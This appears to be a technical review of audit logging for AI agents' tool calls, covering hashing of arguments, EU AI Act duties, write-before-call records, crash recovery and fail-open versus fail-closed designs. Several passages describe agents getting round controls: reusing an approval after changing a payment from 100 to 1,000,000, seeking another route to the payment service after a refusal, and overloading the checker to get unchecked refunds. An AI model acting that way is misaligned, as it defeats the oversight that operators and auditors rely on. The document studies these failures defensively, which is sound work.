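These lists may well change. In November 2026, the IETF held its first session on auditing agents, a preliminary meeting in San Francisco to discuss what a working group might cover. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions.

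### Keeping the content without exposing it

Sharif and Farley both ban raw arguments because a complete log of a customer-service agent's calls is a second copy of the shop's customer data, often with weaker protection. It may hold names, addresses, complaints about medical products, and any password the agent passed to a tool. An operator can store the raw values, remove some of them, or replace them with hashes.

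Auditors can learn the most from raw values, but storing them also creates the most risk. Redaction works well for values that no auditor needs, such as passwords and card numbers. However, if the developer who writes the redaction rule guesses wrong about what an auditor will need, nobody can restore the value afterwards. For example, a developer might redact email addresses as a matter of course, and so remove the only argument that shows whether a confidential document left the company.

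Storing only a hash of a call's arguments is a compromise, and people often expect too much of it. If the shop does this for a refund and somebody later produces the original request, an auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that these were the arguments the writer recorded. The evidence is stronger when two writers each compute a hash. In Zhao's example, the agent's log contains the hash of an email attachment, and the mail gateway computes its own hash of the file it delivers. If the two match, the auditor knows, without opening the file, that the agent's entry and the delivery both refer to it.

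But this check requires the original request. Without it, an auditor can tell from the hash that the agent sent some arguments, but not what they were, so for record fidelity the field counts as missing. The comparison must also be exact, because "450" and "450.00" produce completely different hashes. The drafts therefore specify how software must arrange the data before hashing it. An auditor can't search hashes for refunds above 200 dollars or add up the refund amounts.

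Sharif does allow operators to keep raw data "for debugging", in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the record's id. This is reasonable, but an audit of refund amounts would then depend on the debugging store. The draft's retention periods apply to the audit records, so an operator could delete the raw data after a week and keep the hashes for a year, even though the hashes can't be interpreted without it.

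Hashes can also reveal more than their users intend, because anyone can guess an input, hash it and compare the results. Suppose an employee knows an order number and wants the amount. There are only 50,000 possible amounts up to 500 dollars, to the cent, and a laptop can hash them all in less than a second. If the order could be any one of a million, there are 50 billion combinations, which a good graphics card can try within a minute. Sharif's draft says that a hash of the full content "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is true of the calculation but doesn't rule out guessing. Elsewhere the draft tells operators to find records that contain personal data "even in hashed form", and it is safer to assume, as that instruction does, that hashed data can still be personal.

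Farley's draft includes an optional protection against guessing. For each field, the software generates a salt, a random value of at least 16 bytes, and hashes the field's name, value and salt together. To guess the amount, an attacker would also have to guess its salt, which has at least 2<sup>128</sup> possible values. The salts also let the shop disclose one field, such as the amount, without revealing the currency, customer or order.

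1. The software hashes each field with its own salt, which gives four hashes.
2. It hashes the amount and currency hashes together, and likewise the customer and order hashes.
3. It hashes those two results together into a single value, the root, and puts only the root in the signed receipt.
4. Later, the shop gives an auditor the amount, the amount's salt, the currency hash and the combined hash for customer and order.
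5. The auditor hashes the amount with its salt, combines the result with the other two hashes in order, and compares the answer with the root in the receipt.

If they match, the auditor knows that the receipt was made for this amount without learning anything about the customer. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and it works for any number of fields.

The scheme still depends on the operator to keep the values and the salts, and an operator who doesn't want to disclose the amount can say the salt is lost. A match shows only that the writer committed to the amount at the time, not that the amount was true. Farley's draft also bans tool arguments from receipts but allows an optional preview of the first 256 characters of hashed data, which can include the tool's input. The refund's arguments are well under 256 characters, so the preview would contain all of them.

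Keeping complete records can also conflict with European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Sharif proposes replacing a deleted entry with a tombstone that keeps its id, time and type of action. This preserves coverage but gives up fidelity, since an auditor can still see that the agent called a tool, but not which one. The draft sets the tombstone's outcome to "success" whatever happened in the original call, so anyone counting failures would have to exclude tombstones first. It also recommends keeping any existing hash of the deleted content. If the content was short and predictable and the hash was unsalted, someone could use the hash to guess the content.

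The decidability result suggests that the operator should list the rules an auditor will need to check and keep the fields those rules mention in readable form. For the refund, these are the order, amount, currency and approver. No shop rule mentions the text of the complaint, so a salted hash of it would be enough. Internal identifiers also help protect privacy, since "customer:88120" means little to a thief who has the log but not the customer database. Receipts like Farley's would then be useful as a second, less detailed record to show outsiders.

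### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, the main law on the subject, doesn't settle any of these choices. Article 12 requires that a high-risk AI system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and overseeing its operation. The article lists no per-call fields and doesn't mention tool calls, arguments, authority or responses.

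Article 12 comes close to a field list only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These requirements apply to each use of a system, not to each tool call.

Article 19 requires providers, who develop a high-risk system or put their name on it, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. If an employer buys an agent that ranks job applicants, the vendor may control some of the logs and the employer others, and each must keep the logs it controls. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so none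 of this would apply to it.

The duties are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. According to Zhao, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Sharif's draft still gives the old date of August 2026.

Technical standards could supply the detail that the Act leaves out. A European standard on logging would matter most, because once the EU formally accepts a standard for this purpose, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The candidate is the draft standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The August 2026 revision of *Agent Audit Trail* still cites it under that draft name. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system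 logging, was also in draft in 2025. Sharif claims that *Agent Audit Trail* supports both, but describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes, so that claim is a poor guide to what either standard will require.

Existing frameworks are no more specific. Stone (2026) notes in *AIVS* that the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires event logging but defines no data structure, and that NIST, the US standards agency, deliberately avoids prescribing formats in its risk framework. A company could therefore comply with the letter of both and still have a log that nobody could use to work out how much its agent refunded.

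## Why write the record before the call finishes?

In the sample record of the refund, the gateway stored an intent entry, waited six seconds for the payment service, and then stored an outcome entry. A single entry at the end could hold the same fields and take one write instead of two. But if the gateway crashed during those six seconds, it would never write that entry, even though the payment service might already have sent the customer $450.

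### Four places to crash

The gateway handles each call in this order:

```
store(intent)                     # who, which tool, what arguments
response = call_tool(arguments)   # the refund happens here
store(outcome)                    # response, status, end time
return response
```

It can crash at four points:

1. Before it has stored the intent entry. The payment service has received no request.
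2. After it has stored the intent entry but before it calls the payment service. No money has moved.
3. After the payment service has issued the refund but before the gateway has stored the outcome entry.
4. After it has stored both entries.

What the log holds after a restart depends on the design:

| Crash point | Refund issued? | One entry afterwards | One entry beforehand | Intent plus outcome |
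|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the intent entry | No | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2. Before the call | No | Nothing | Request | Intent only |
| 3. After the refund | Yes | Nothing | Request | Intent only |
| 4. After everything | Yes | Request and result | Request | Intent and outcome |

Only the first design can leave a completed refund with no trace in the log. After a crash at point 3, its log looks the same as if the customer had never complained, so nobody has a reason to investigate. The payment service has its own record of the refund, but someone would have to think to look there.

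Writing a single entry before the call prevents this, but the log then looks the same at points 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the gateway crashed during one of last month's forty refunds. If it writes an entry only before each call, the log doesn't show which of the forty went through. With a second entry after each call, the log shows the outcome of thirty-nine refunds, and the shop has only one to look into.

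Points 2 and 3 still look alike, and reordering the writes can't distinguish them. The log and the payment service are separate systems, so the gateway can't write to the log and move the money in one indivisible step.

Developers can add both entries without rewriting every tool. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) gives an example in Rust, where one line above a function attaches an audit component that runs before the function, after it, and after an error. If the component didn't run after errors, a call that returned an error would leave an unmatched intent, just as a crash does. Yu's sample entries identify the call only by the function's name, so developers would also need to record the call id to match outcomes to intents when two refunds run at once.

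### Where the idea comes from

Databases have written the record first for decades. Moving 450 dollars between two accounts takes a withdrawal and a deposit, and a crash after the withdrawal but before the deposit would make the money disappear. With write-ahead logging, the database describes each change in a log on disk before it changes the tables. After a crash, it reads the log, repeats any confirmed changes that had not reached the tables, and reverses the changes of unfinished transactions. The standard reference is ARIES, a recovery method published in 1992. *No Decision Without a Record* cites it for the rule that the log must reach the disk before the database confirms a transaction.

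Workflow engines, which run long business processes, apply the same idea to actions. They record each decision before starting the step it schedules (Arslan, *Janus*, 2026), and replay this history to recover from a crash. However, their developers did not design the history as evidence for an outside auditor.

A database can repeat or reverse a change by itself because it controls both its log and its tables. The gateway, however, doesn't control the payment service. It can't reverse a refund by editing its own log, and if it simply repeats the request, the customer may get 900 dollars. The intent entry shows which refund is in doubt, but the gateway has to look outside its log to find out whether that refund went through.

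### "Stored" has to mean on disk

The crash-point table is correct only if a stored entry survives a crash. A program that writes to a file usually gets a confirmation while the data is still in memory. To make sure the entry survives, the program has to request a flush, which forces the data onto the disk, and wait for the flush to finish.

PostgreSQL waits for the flush by default. Asynchronous commit skips that wait, and it is the setting that lost seven decisions in the test described earlier. PostgreSQL's documentation warns against using it for cases like this one. If the gateway stored its intent entries with asynchronous commit, a crash in the next few hundred milliseconds could leave a completed refund with no record, even though the gateway wrote the entry before issuing the refund.

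*No Decision Without a Record* reports an argument by Beshane that a system can't both guarantee that its evidence survives a crash and confirm a decision before making the evidence durable. This is almost true by definition, but it rules out letting a gateway queue the intent entry in memory and call the tool at once. A crash could erase the queued entry after the tool has already been called.

An entry can be lost even after a flush is confirmed. Arslan ran some measurements in Docker Desktop, which runs software inside a virtual machine, and warns that its virtual disk may confirm a flush it has not made. An entry saved on one disk can also be missing from the backup machine. In one of Arslan's tests, a log server was killed partway through a stream of writes and a backup took over, but one confirmed write in 40 was lost.

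### Settling an unmatched intent

An intent entry proves that the gateway was about to make the call, not that it did. A crash may have stopped the call, but so may other failures. *No Decision Without a Record* describes three ways in which its service can record permission for a call that the client then refuses to run. The database may store the record but lose its confirmation, so that the service reports a failure; the service may crash before it answers; or the answer may arrive after the client has stopped waiting. The paper calls these errors "the safe direction", which is fair because a reviewer can see an extra entry and investigate it, but has nothing to notice when an entry is missing.

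To settle such an entry, the gateway has to ask the system that would have carried out the action:

1. After a restart, the gateway lists every intent entry without an outcome.
2. For each one, it asks the payment service whether a refund exists for that request.
3. If the refund exists, the gateway stores an outcome entry with the confirmation number and a note that it recovered the result later.
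4. If the refund doesn't exist, the gateway records that the call had no effect, and the agent or a person decides whether to try again.
5. If the payment service can't say, the entry stays open and a person investigates.

A "no" in step 4 can go out of date, because the original request may be delayed in the network and arrive after the gateway has sent a second one. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the gateway sends with the request. If two requests arrive with the same key, the payment service issues one refund and answers the second request with the stored result of the first.

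The gateway must store the key in the intent entry or be able to compute it from that entry. Otherwise it would create a new key after the restart, and the payment service would treat the retry as a new refund. A duplicate refund could also happen if the harness just restarted the agent, because the model might read the complaint again and produce a new tool call with a new id, so it is safer to settle the open intents before the model continues.

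Retrying with the same key can also replace the question in step 2. But if the first request never arrived, the retry will issue the refund, whereas the question would have no effect. Issuing the refund would be wrong if, for example, a staff member had withdrawn the approval in the meantime.

### Why a retry key is not enough

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much each of these measures contributes. Xu built a small system that runs agents' tool calls and a target system where those calls could add an alert, update a ticket or change the state of a case. The target kept its own list of what the calls had done, so Xu could check the agent system's records against it. Xu collected 96 model responses in advance and replayed them while injecting ten kinds of fault, in 7,513 trials on each of Windows and Linux.

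The full version stored an intent before each call, sent an idempotency key, and consulted the target after a fault. Another version did everything except consult the target. Three simpler versions had neither the stored intent nor protection against repeats. The clearest comparison comes from 100 Linux trials per version in which the target carried out the action but its response was lost or delayed:

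| Version | Repeated the action | Could not tell what had happened | Eventually completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Stored intent and key, target not consulted | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Full version | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The paper takes its title from the result in the middle row. The key prevented every repeat, but after each fault the system still couldn't determine whether the action had happened. In the shop, the customer would not get a second refund, but nobody could say whether the first had gone through.

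The simpler versions repeated only 66 actions because the target rejected second attempts at the third type of call. It changed a case's state only if the case was still in the expected earlier state. A payment service that refuses to refund an order twice gives the same protection. However, the retry then returns an error even though the first attempt succeeded, so a gateway that recorded only that error would report a completed refund as a failure.

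Xu also removed the stored intent and the related completion record, but kept the key. In all 170 relevant trials, the action took place and the system had no final record of it. This follows almost by definition, since Xu had removed the part that keeps such records. Recovery succeeded in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version, which is more informative. Because Xu removed several parts together, the result doesn't show which of them was necessary.

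An action can also stay unresolved without a crash. When Xu made the system fail to write its evidence after a call, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved instead of marking them complete. The full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version.

Xu wrote both the agent system and the target, and the thousands of trials reuse only 24 constructed cases. The table comes from a follow-up that Xu designed after seeing the first results, because Xu could not confirm from the original runs that these particular faults had occurred. The rates are weak evidence of how often real agents repeat refunds. They do show that preventing a repeat and finding out what happened are separate tasks, which would be true of other systems too.

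### Holding the action back

Janus, Arslan's open-source system, stores more than an intent before it lets an action happen. It also stores the decision to allow the action and any answer from a person or a checking program on which that decision depends. If the shop's agent reached the payment service through Janus's proxy for Model Context Protocol tools, a refund would go like this:

1. Janus logs the proposal, including the order and the amount.
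2. It checks the proposal against the shop's rules, using only facts in the log. If a rule requires approval, Janus waits and logs the person's answer.
3. It logs the verdict, with the version of the policy and the grounds.
4. If the verdict is to allow the refund, Janus logs that it is about to release the call, and only then sends it. If the verdict is to refuse, the payment service never receives the request.

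Because every decision depends only on the log, a restarted Janus can read the log and continue, and an auditor can later recompute each verdict without running the model.

Arslan tested this by killing the program that coordinates the steps. The kills came at every transition in scenarios such as a failed step, a refusal and a payment waiting for release, 144 with the program running inside the test and 81 with it running as a separate service. The resumed work always ended the same way as an uninterrupted run. In another test, Arslan killed the log writer 81,033 times over a total of 72 hours and found no damage to the log.

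Killing the process tests recovery well but storage less well. When a process dies, the operating system still holds the data it had written and can save it afterwards, so even a program that never flushed its data to disk might pass. *No Decision Without a Record* reports that the developers of Tracekit, another recorder for agents, acknowledge this limit in their own kill tests. A power cut would be a stricter test of storage.

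Janus can also deliver a call twice if the receiving system crashes partway through. It stores an idempotency key for each release, but its proxy doesn't pass the key on to the tool. For the refund, only the payment service's own checks could then prevent a double payment.

The delay is small under light load. Janus added a median of 5.4 milliseconds to a step when it handled one step at a time with an empty log, and 13.5 milliseconds when it handled eight at a time with 2,000 earlier jobs in the log. Either delay is negligible in a refund that takes six seconds. With 64 steps at a time, the median was around Arslan's limit of 25 milliseconds, and with 256 it reached 66. Checking the rules took at most 0.02 milliseconds, and reading the log took most of the rest. These figures come from the Docker setup with the doubtful flush, so a real disk could be slower. In runs with a real model on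 a Mac that did force data to the disk, Janus added a median of 136 to 162 milliseconds to a completed four-step job.

Janus holds calls back only when they go through the proxy. If developers use a software library instead, the agent's own program makes the call after Janus has stored its verdict. That program could ignore a refusal and issue the refund anyway. Janus's log would then show the refusal, and only the payment service's records would show the payment.

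Arslan also found a serious flaw while preparing an experiment, after Janus had passed all of its own checks. Janus tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step, but not to the details of the proposal. An agent could request approval for a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while it waited, and use the approval for the larger payment. Every entry was on disk in time, and each verdict looked valid on its own. Arslan changed Janus to lock the proposal when it requests approval, then had to close five ways around that fix. An early entry is therefore good evidence of approval only if it contains the arguments that the tool later receives.

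### Deciding first and logging later

Many systems check a call before it runs but store the record afterwards. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such system, the Open Agent Passport. It checks each tool call against a policy while the agent waits, and refuses the call if the policy service is unavailable. The median decision takes 53 milliseconds, including signing. The service returns the decision and then writes it to the audit log, which takes about 9 milliseconds more.

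If the service crashes in those 9 milliseconds, the agent has permission to issue the refund but the log has no entry for it. If the write fails for another reason, the service can't take the permission back. Uchibeke calls the system auditable because every decision produces a signed log entry, but an auditor can only check entries that reach storage.

Logging later seems to save little time here. Waiting for the write would raise the median latency to about 62 milliseconds, while Uchibeke estimates that tools typically take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the passport, does not test what happens to the log in a crash. The argument for logging later is stronger when the log is slow or down, because the agent can keep working, but an operator who chooses this is putting availability ahead of a complete record and should say so.

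### Which calls need an early entry?

Besides surviving a crash, an early record can show that a policy check came before the action. The first version of Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, in March 2026, had no rule on when to write a record. The August revision added one because, Sharif explains, a log written afterwards could follow the format while "providing no evidence that a policy check actually prevented an action".

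The revised format requires a pre-execution record of any decision to deny a call or refer it to a person. For systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, it also requires one for any action that changes an outside system, moves money or delegates work to another agent. These actions need a second record afterwards, which should refer to the first. For everything else, the operator can choose.

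The shop's agent is probably not high-risk, so the draft requires an early record when policy denies a refund but allows a single late record when the agent pays one. That makes sense if the aim is to prove that denials were enforced. To keep track of money after a crash, however, the shop needs the early record for paid refunds, because denied ones move no money. It would do better to follow the high-risk rule for every refund.

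The draft also requires a recovery record after a crash, to document the gap. With an intent entry written before the call, the gateway could identify which refund it had been processing when it crashed. If it wrote only after the call finished, it could record only that it had crashed.

A writer could label a late record as an early one. Sharif forbids this, but the label doesn't show when the record was written. The draft's optional timestamps from an outside authority help because the shop can compare them with the refund time in the payment service's records.

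The case for early entries is weakest for low-risk reads, such as looking up an order. If the gateway crashes during a lookup, no money has moved and no data has changed, so the agent can repeat it. An agent may make several lookups for each refund, so an extra flush for every lookup would add up. One entry after the call is probably enough, and the draft allows it.

Some reads are risky, however. As in the Copilot case, people investigating a leak may need to know which files were opened, and an agent can receive a file's contents just before a crash prevents the entry from being written. Fetching a web page also looks like a read, but the address can reveal a customer's details to whoever runs the site. The early entry is worth the delay for reads of personal or confidential data and for any request that leaves the company.

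Somebody also has to judge correctly which calls need a record written first. Janus requires every step to have either a check or a way to undo it, unless the developer has declared the step free of effects. A wrong declaration removes that protection. Developers do misjudge such things, as Crane did with the key that PocketOS's agent found. A sensible default is to write the record first for every call, and to exempt a tool only after somebody has confirmed that it changes nothing and exposes nothing sensitive.

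## Does recording first hold up when systems fail, and what does it cost?

If an agent may not act until its record is on disk, a crash of the log's database forces the shop to either stop issuing refunds or issue them unrecorded. In *No Decision Without a Record*, the source of the asynchronous-commit test described earlier, Animesh Shaw measured how well records survive such failures and how much overhead protecting them adds.

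### A service that stores the record before it answers

Oathpost, the system Shaw built and tested, decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run. A library in the agent's program wraps every tool, so that each call first sends a request to Oathpost's decision service. For a refund, the service would do the following:

1. Check that it has the current version of the shop's policy.
2. Read recent call counts from Redis, a store that keeps its data in memory.
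3. Look up the tool in a PostgreSQL database.
4. Evaluate the policy with two separate programs, which must agree on every rule.
5. Check permissions, approvals and budgets, and whether an operator has switched the agent off.
6. Add the decision to a hash-chained log in PostgreSQL and wait for the database to confirm it.
7. Build the answer and send it.

The service doesn't produce an answer until step 6 has succeeded. If the write or an earlier step fails, the service normally returns an error instead of a decision, and the library applies the fail mode the operator has chosen. It refuses the call in fail-closed mode, while in fail-open mode it runs the call and writes a gap marker, an entry showing that the call ran without the normal record. Oathpost defaults to fail-open, so an operator who wants the strict guarantee has to switch to fail-closed.

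The operator also decides whether to enforce policy on a particular agent. Under the "enforce" setting, a denied call doesn't run. Under "observe", Oathpost records the denial but lets the call run, which is useful for trying out new rules.

### Thirteen ways to break it

Shaw calls the record complete if it has five properties:

1. If a client received a decision, the log has exactly one record of it, with the same result.
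2. No request has more than one decision record.
3. Every decision record belongs to a request that a client actually sent.
4. The hash chain verifies, with no missing or repeated sequence numbers.
5. A fail-closed, enforcing agent runs a call only after a recorded "allow", and every call by a fail-open, observing agent leaves a decision record or a gap marker.

The log alone isn't enough to confirm the first property, because a chain that has lost its newest entries still verifies. The test client therefore gave each request a unique id and kept its own list of the answers it received. After each run, Shaw killed the decision service so it could write nothing more, and a program then compared the client's list with the log.

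Each run lasted 75 seconds, at 30 requests a second. Most faults began after 20 seconds and ended after 40. Shaw stopped, killed, froze and slowed the database, cut the network connection to it, and filled its storage. In other runs, Shaw killed the decision service itself, or killed or froze either Redis or one of the policy programs. The slow database and the cut connection each had two variants, making 13 faults in all. Shaw ran each fault five times and did five runs without a fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

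The clients received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 errors, and another 1,668 requests got no answer. Every decision they received was in the log exactly once. The checker found no duplicates and no records without a request, and it verified all 70 chains. In the full-storage runs, the service kept answering for a few seconds until it had used up the remaining 512 KB, then refused every request, as intended. It recovered within about a second of the space being freed.

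A checker that never finds anything may be broken, so Shaw repeated the database crash with asynchronous commit, which should lose records. The checker found the seven missing decisions, even though every chain still verified. The crash lost records in all five asynchronous runs and in none of the five runs with the normal setting. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that split would be 1 in 252.

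Shaw reports no losses in 125,112 decisions, but this doesn't establish a very low failure rate, and Shaw doesn't claim it does. The risk is in the few hundred milliseconds around each fault. Nearly all of the decisions were nowhere near one, and most types of fault occurred only five times. As in the Janus tests, killing a process doesn't show that entries would survive a power cut. The deliberate failure checked only the first property. One person wrote both the system and the checker, and everything ran on a single Windows laptop that was also in ordinary use.

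### A log of decisions, not of refunds

The faults did produce the safer error described earlier, an extra record of a call that may never have run:

- **Refused but recorded: 1 request.** This happened during a database crash.
- **Unanswered but recorded: 287 requests.** A slow database accounted for 205 of these.
- **Late: 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of the total.** The answer took more than two seconds, after which Oathpost's library would have given up.

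In each case a fail-closed library refuses the call, so the log can contain an "allow" for a refund that never went out. The shop's manager could therefore get too high a total by adding up the allowed refunds. Denials can mislead too, because an agent set to "observe" still runs the calls that Oathpost records as denied. The log in effect holds intent entries without outcome entries, so the manager would need another log to check whether a refund went out.

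The client in those 70 runs only collected answers. Shaw also tested the real library in 20 runs totaling 17,810 calls, killing the database, the decision service or Redis partway through. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded "allow", and every fail-open call left a decision record or a gap marker. In the runs where the database crashed, the library refused 199 of 2,183 fail-closed calls and ran all 1,888 fail-open calls, 62 of them with a gap marker.

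In the Redis runs, 65 calls got two records. When Redis is down, the service can still decide calls for an observing agent without the call counts, but it waits a second for each failed lookup. For these calls, the library timed out after two seconds, wrote a gap marker and ran the call, and the service still went on to record a decision. Both records are accurate, but adding the number of decisions to the number of gap markers counts those calls twice.

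Matching the two records by call id avoids the double count. Shaw also suggests two changes that were not in the version tested. The library could send its deadline with the request, so that the service can refuse a decision that would arrive too late, and each gap marker could refer to the decision the library gave up on. Reading the code also revealed a possible source of duplicates that no run triggered. If a client retried after a "refused but recorded" error, the service would evaluate the request again and record it a second time.

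### What the guarantee costs

At 20 decisions a second, the median answer took 28 milliseconds. The average decision took the service 28.6 milliseconds, including 12.9 milliseconds (45%) to write the log entry. As with Janus, the delay is negligible for a refund.

The tighter limit is on how many decisions one customer organisation can make. Each entry in a hash chain depends on the one before, so the service has to add entries one at a time. It locks the end of the chain for about 13 milliseconds per entry, which allows at most

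1,000 / 13 = 77 entries per second.

The whole service sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The five repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9, so the number is rough even on the same laptop. Organisations have separate chains and don't wait for each other. Four organisations, each with its own copy of the service, completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one when both setups were saturated.

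A shop with forty refunds a month will never reach this limit, but a large company might. Shaw cites a load test in which PayPal's gateway handled more than 2,200 requests a second. If each chain handles 58.5 a second, that traffic would need about 38 chains.

Waiting for the disk flush took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Four exchanges with the database took an estimated 4.5, and Shaw attributes the other 6 mainly to preparing the entry, but did not time that step. Switching to asynchronous commit, which lost records in every crash, therefore raised the sustained rate on this machine only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, a difference well within the noise.

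Distance from the database matters more. If each of the four exchanges took 3 milliseconds longer, as it might with the database in another data centre, the lock would last 25 milliseconds instead of 13 and the limit would fall by about half. These figures are calculated, but the slow-database runs also showed that delay reduces throughput. With 100 milliseconds added to each exchange, clients received about one decision a second, and with 500 milliseconds, about one every eight seconds. Shaw proposes combining the four exchanges into one, or letting several entries share a flush. Both changes would still write the record before sending the answer, but neither has been measured yet.

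### Why other published figures look so different

In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured a much larger slowdown from waiting for records to reach disk. The engine checks a request against a policy, writes a record and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record is durable. On an Apple M4 Pro with four threads, it handled 27,193 requests a second when it left records in the operating system's memory, and about 242 when it flushed each record to disk. The median time per request rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

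Beshane found that flushing cut the rate by a factor of about 112, while on Shaw's laptop it hardly mattered. The two results are compatible. Most of Beshane's 16 milliseconds is queueing, because the engine writes one record at a time while the other threads wait. With a single thread, the median was about 4 milliseconds, not far from the 2.5 that Shaw attributes to a flush. The ratios differ because the flush accounts for nearly all of the time in Beshane's engine, which checks one simple policy in under a microsecond and writes to a local file. Oathpost also has to consult two policy programs, Redis, and a database.

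Beshane's earlier paper described a system that produced audit proofs asynchronously. The released prototype didn't reproduce that paper's performance claims, so Beshane rebuilt the system. The new paper describes its result as a trade-off, "not a 'free' asynchronous audit path".

Aegis appears to add less overhead than Oathpost. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents it as a firewall for tool calls. It scans a call's arguments, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Nian and colleagues, who include two of Aegis's developers, report a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, with 99% under 23.1 milliseconds. That time covers extracting the arguments, a network request, classifying the risk and checking the policy. They don't list waiting for a record to reach the disk, although Aegis also produces signed, hash-chained records. Their result is therefore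 good evidence that checking a call before it runs adds little delay, but not that recording it first would also add little.

| System | What the time covers | Median time | Record on disk before the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oathpost | A whole decision at 20 a second | 28 ms | Yes |
| Beshane's engine, buffered | Policy check, write and signature | 0.14 ms | No |
| Beshane's engine, flushed | The same, plus the flush and queueing | 16 ms | Yes |
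| Janus | Delay added to a step, one at a time | 5.4 ms | Requested, but the virtual disk may not have complied |
| Aegis | Argument scan, network request and policy check | 8.3 ms | Not stated |

These systems do different work on different machines, so their speeds shouldn't be ranked against each other. A comparison within one system is more informative. In Xu's experiment, refusing calls without valid authority was enough to block all 100 unauthorised actions, and it was no slower than letting every call through. Adding durable authorisation and logging roughly halved throughput.

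The acceptable delay also depends on how long the tool takes. The evaluation plan in *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, aims for 95% of automatically decided calls to add no more than 5% to the tool's median time. That allows 300 milliseconds for a six-second refund, a target Oathpost would easily meet under light load. But an order lookup that takes 100 milliseconds leaves only 5, and Oathpost would miss that by a wide margin.

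### Refuse the call or let it run?

Even a fast log will sometimes be down, and designers disagree about what should happen then. The Internet-Draft *EP Enforcement Point* (Schrock, 2026) describes failing open as the failure mode that matters, and it requires the component that enforces a decision to fail closed when it is uncertain. *Mandato* aims to record every call even during faults and treats any gap as a defect. Beshane's engine goes further and stops altogether after a failed write, because skipping the entry would leave a hole in the sequence that looks like a lost record.

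On the other side, Shaw reports that Liu and Ni's November 2026 draft *Enforcement Points for Agents* advises that observation-only hooks should generally fail open, so that calls continue when a hook breaks. Such a hook is code that runs at each tool call and can watch the call but not refuse it. The advice is sensible, because a hook with no power to refuse calls shouldn't block them all by breaking. NovaFabric and PayPal's gateway follow the same principle for their monitoring.

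Much of this dispute arises because Schrock writes about components that enforce decisions, while Liu and Ni's advice is about ones that only monitor. The hard cases are logs that do a bit of both. A missing entry is a nuisance if the shop uses its log to see which complaints are common, but if its auditors rely on the log to show that staff approved every refund, the log is part of the control on refunds, even if it never makes a decision.

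Failing closed would rarely delay the shop's refunds. Suppose its log is available 99.9% of the time, or down about 43 minutes a month. With forty refunds spread evenly over the month, an outage would delay one refund roughly every two years. Applying the same policy to every tool call of a busy support agent would interrupt many conversations a month, mostly over harmless lookups.

Failing open also carries the risk that the agent itself may cause the outage. Each copy of Oathpost's decision service accepts up to 64 requests at a time and returns an error for any beyond that, which the library treats like a crash. If refunds failed open, a faulty agent that issued hundreds of them in parallel could overload the service, and some would then go out without a policy check. An attacker could overload it on purpose to get unchecked refunds.

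An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, as the PocketOS case showed. If it can reach the payment service directly, it could issue the refund even after the library has refused it. The model should therefore be told in the error message that the refund is delayed and that the harness will retry it, so that it has less reason to try another route and can tell the customer the truth.

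### Gap markers

Gap markers make failing open much less bad than it sounds. Here is one the shop's harness might write while the gateway is down:

```json
{
  "entry": "gap",
  "call_id": "call-7f58",
  "session_id": "sess-0431",
  "writer": "harness-1",
  "tool": { "name": "look_up_order", "version": "2.0" },
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-10931" },
  "reason": "no answer from gateway after 2 s",
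  "start_time": "2026-11-12T15:20:44Z"
}
```

Oathpost's library flushes its marker to a file on the local disk before it runs the call, and sends it to the central log later. Because the marker is written first, like an intent entry, a crash during the call still leaves a record. Such a flushed write took a median of 0.09 milliseconds on Shaw's laptop. The call runs without the policy check, and it doesn't appear in the central log until the marker is delivered.

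Markers can still be lost if the machine breaks down before sending them, and Shaw didn't test what happens to the local file when the agent's program crashes. If delivery fails and the local disk is full, the library can't write a marker, and the call would leave no record. The call should then wait, unless waiting would be dangerous. Because the marker comes from the agent's own program, it is also weaker evidence than an entry from a separate gateway.

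Ghosh's recorder, Tracekit, lets an operator choose the fail mode for each class of tool, according to Shaw. While the component that signs records (the signer) is unreachable, Tracekit blocks tools in a closed class. Tools in an open class keep running, and the signer writes a signed gap record afterwards. Tracekit's crash test required every confirmed call to be in the log at its confirmed position, and every other call to be in the log or covered by a gap record. Thirty forced kills in each mode lost nothing, but this test didn't cover power cuts either.

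Gap markers are useful only if somebody reads them. A few during a known outage are normal. Markers that keep appearing on an ordinary day suggest that the time limit is too short or the service is overloaded, and a cluster around one agent is worth investigating. After an outage, a reviewer should check each marked call against the policy, because no program checked it at the time.

### Which tools should stop when the log does?

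Arslan's Janus makes developers sort their tools by effect, which is a good start. The classes are no effect, reversible, compensable (a second action can make up for the first), irreversible but possible to hold back, and irreversible as soon as the tool runs. Irreversible actions should normally fail closed, meaning they don't run if the record can't be written. A refund is compensable in principle, since the shop can ask for the money back, but the customer may not return it, so refunds should be treated as irreversible.

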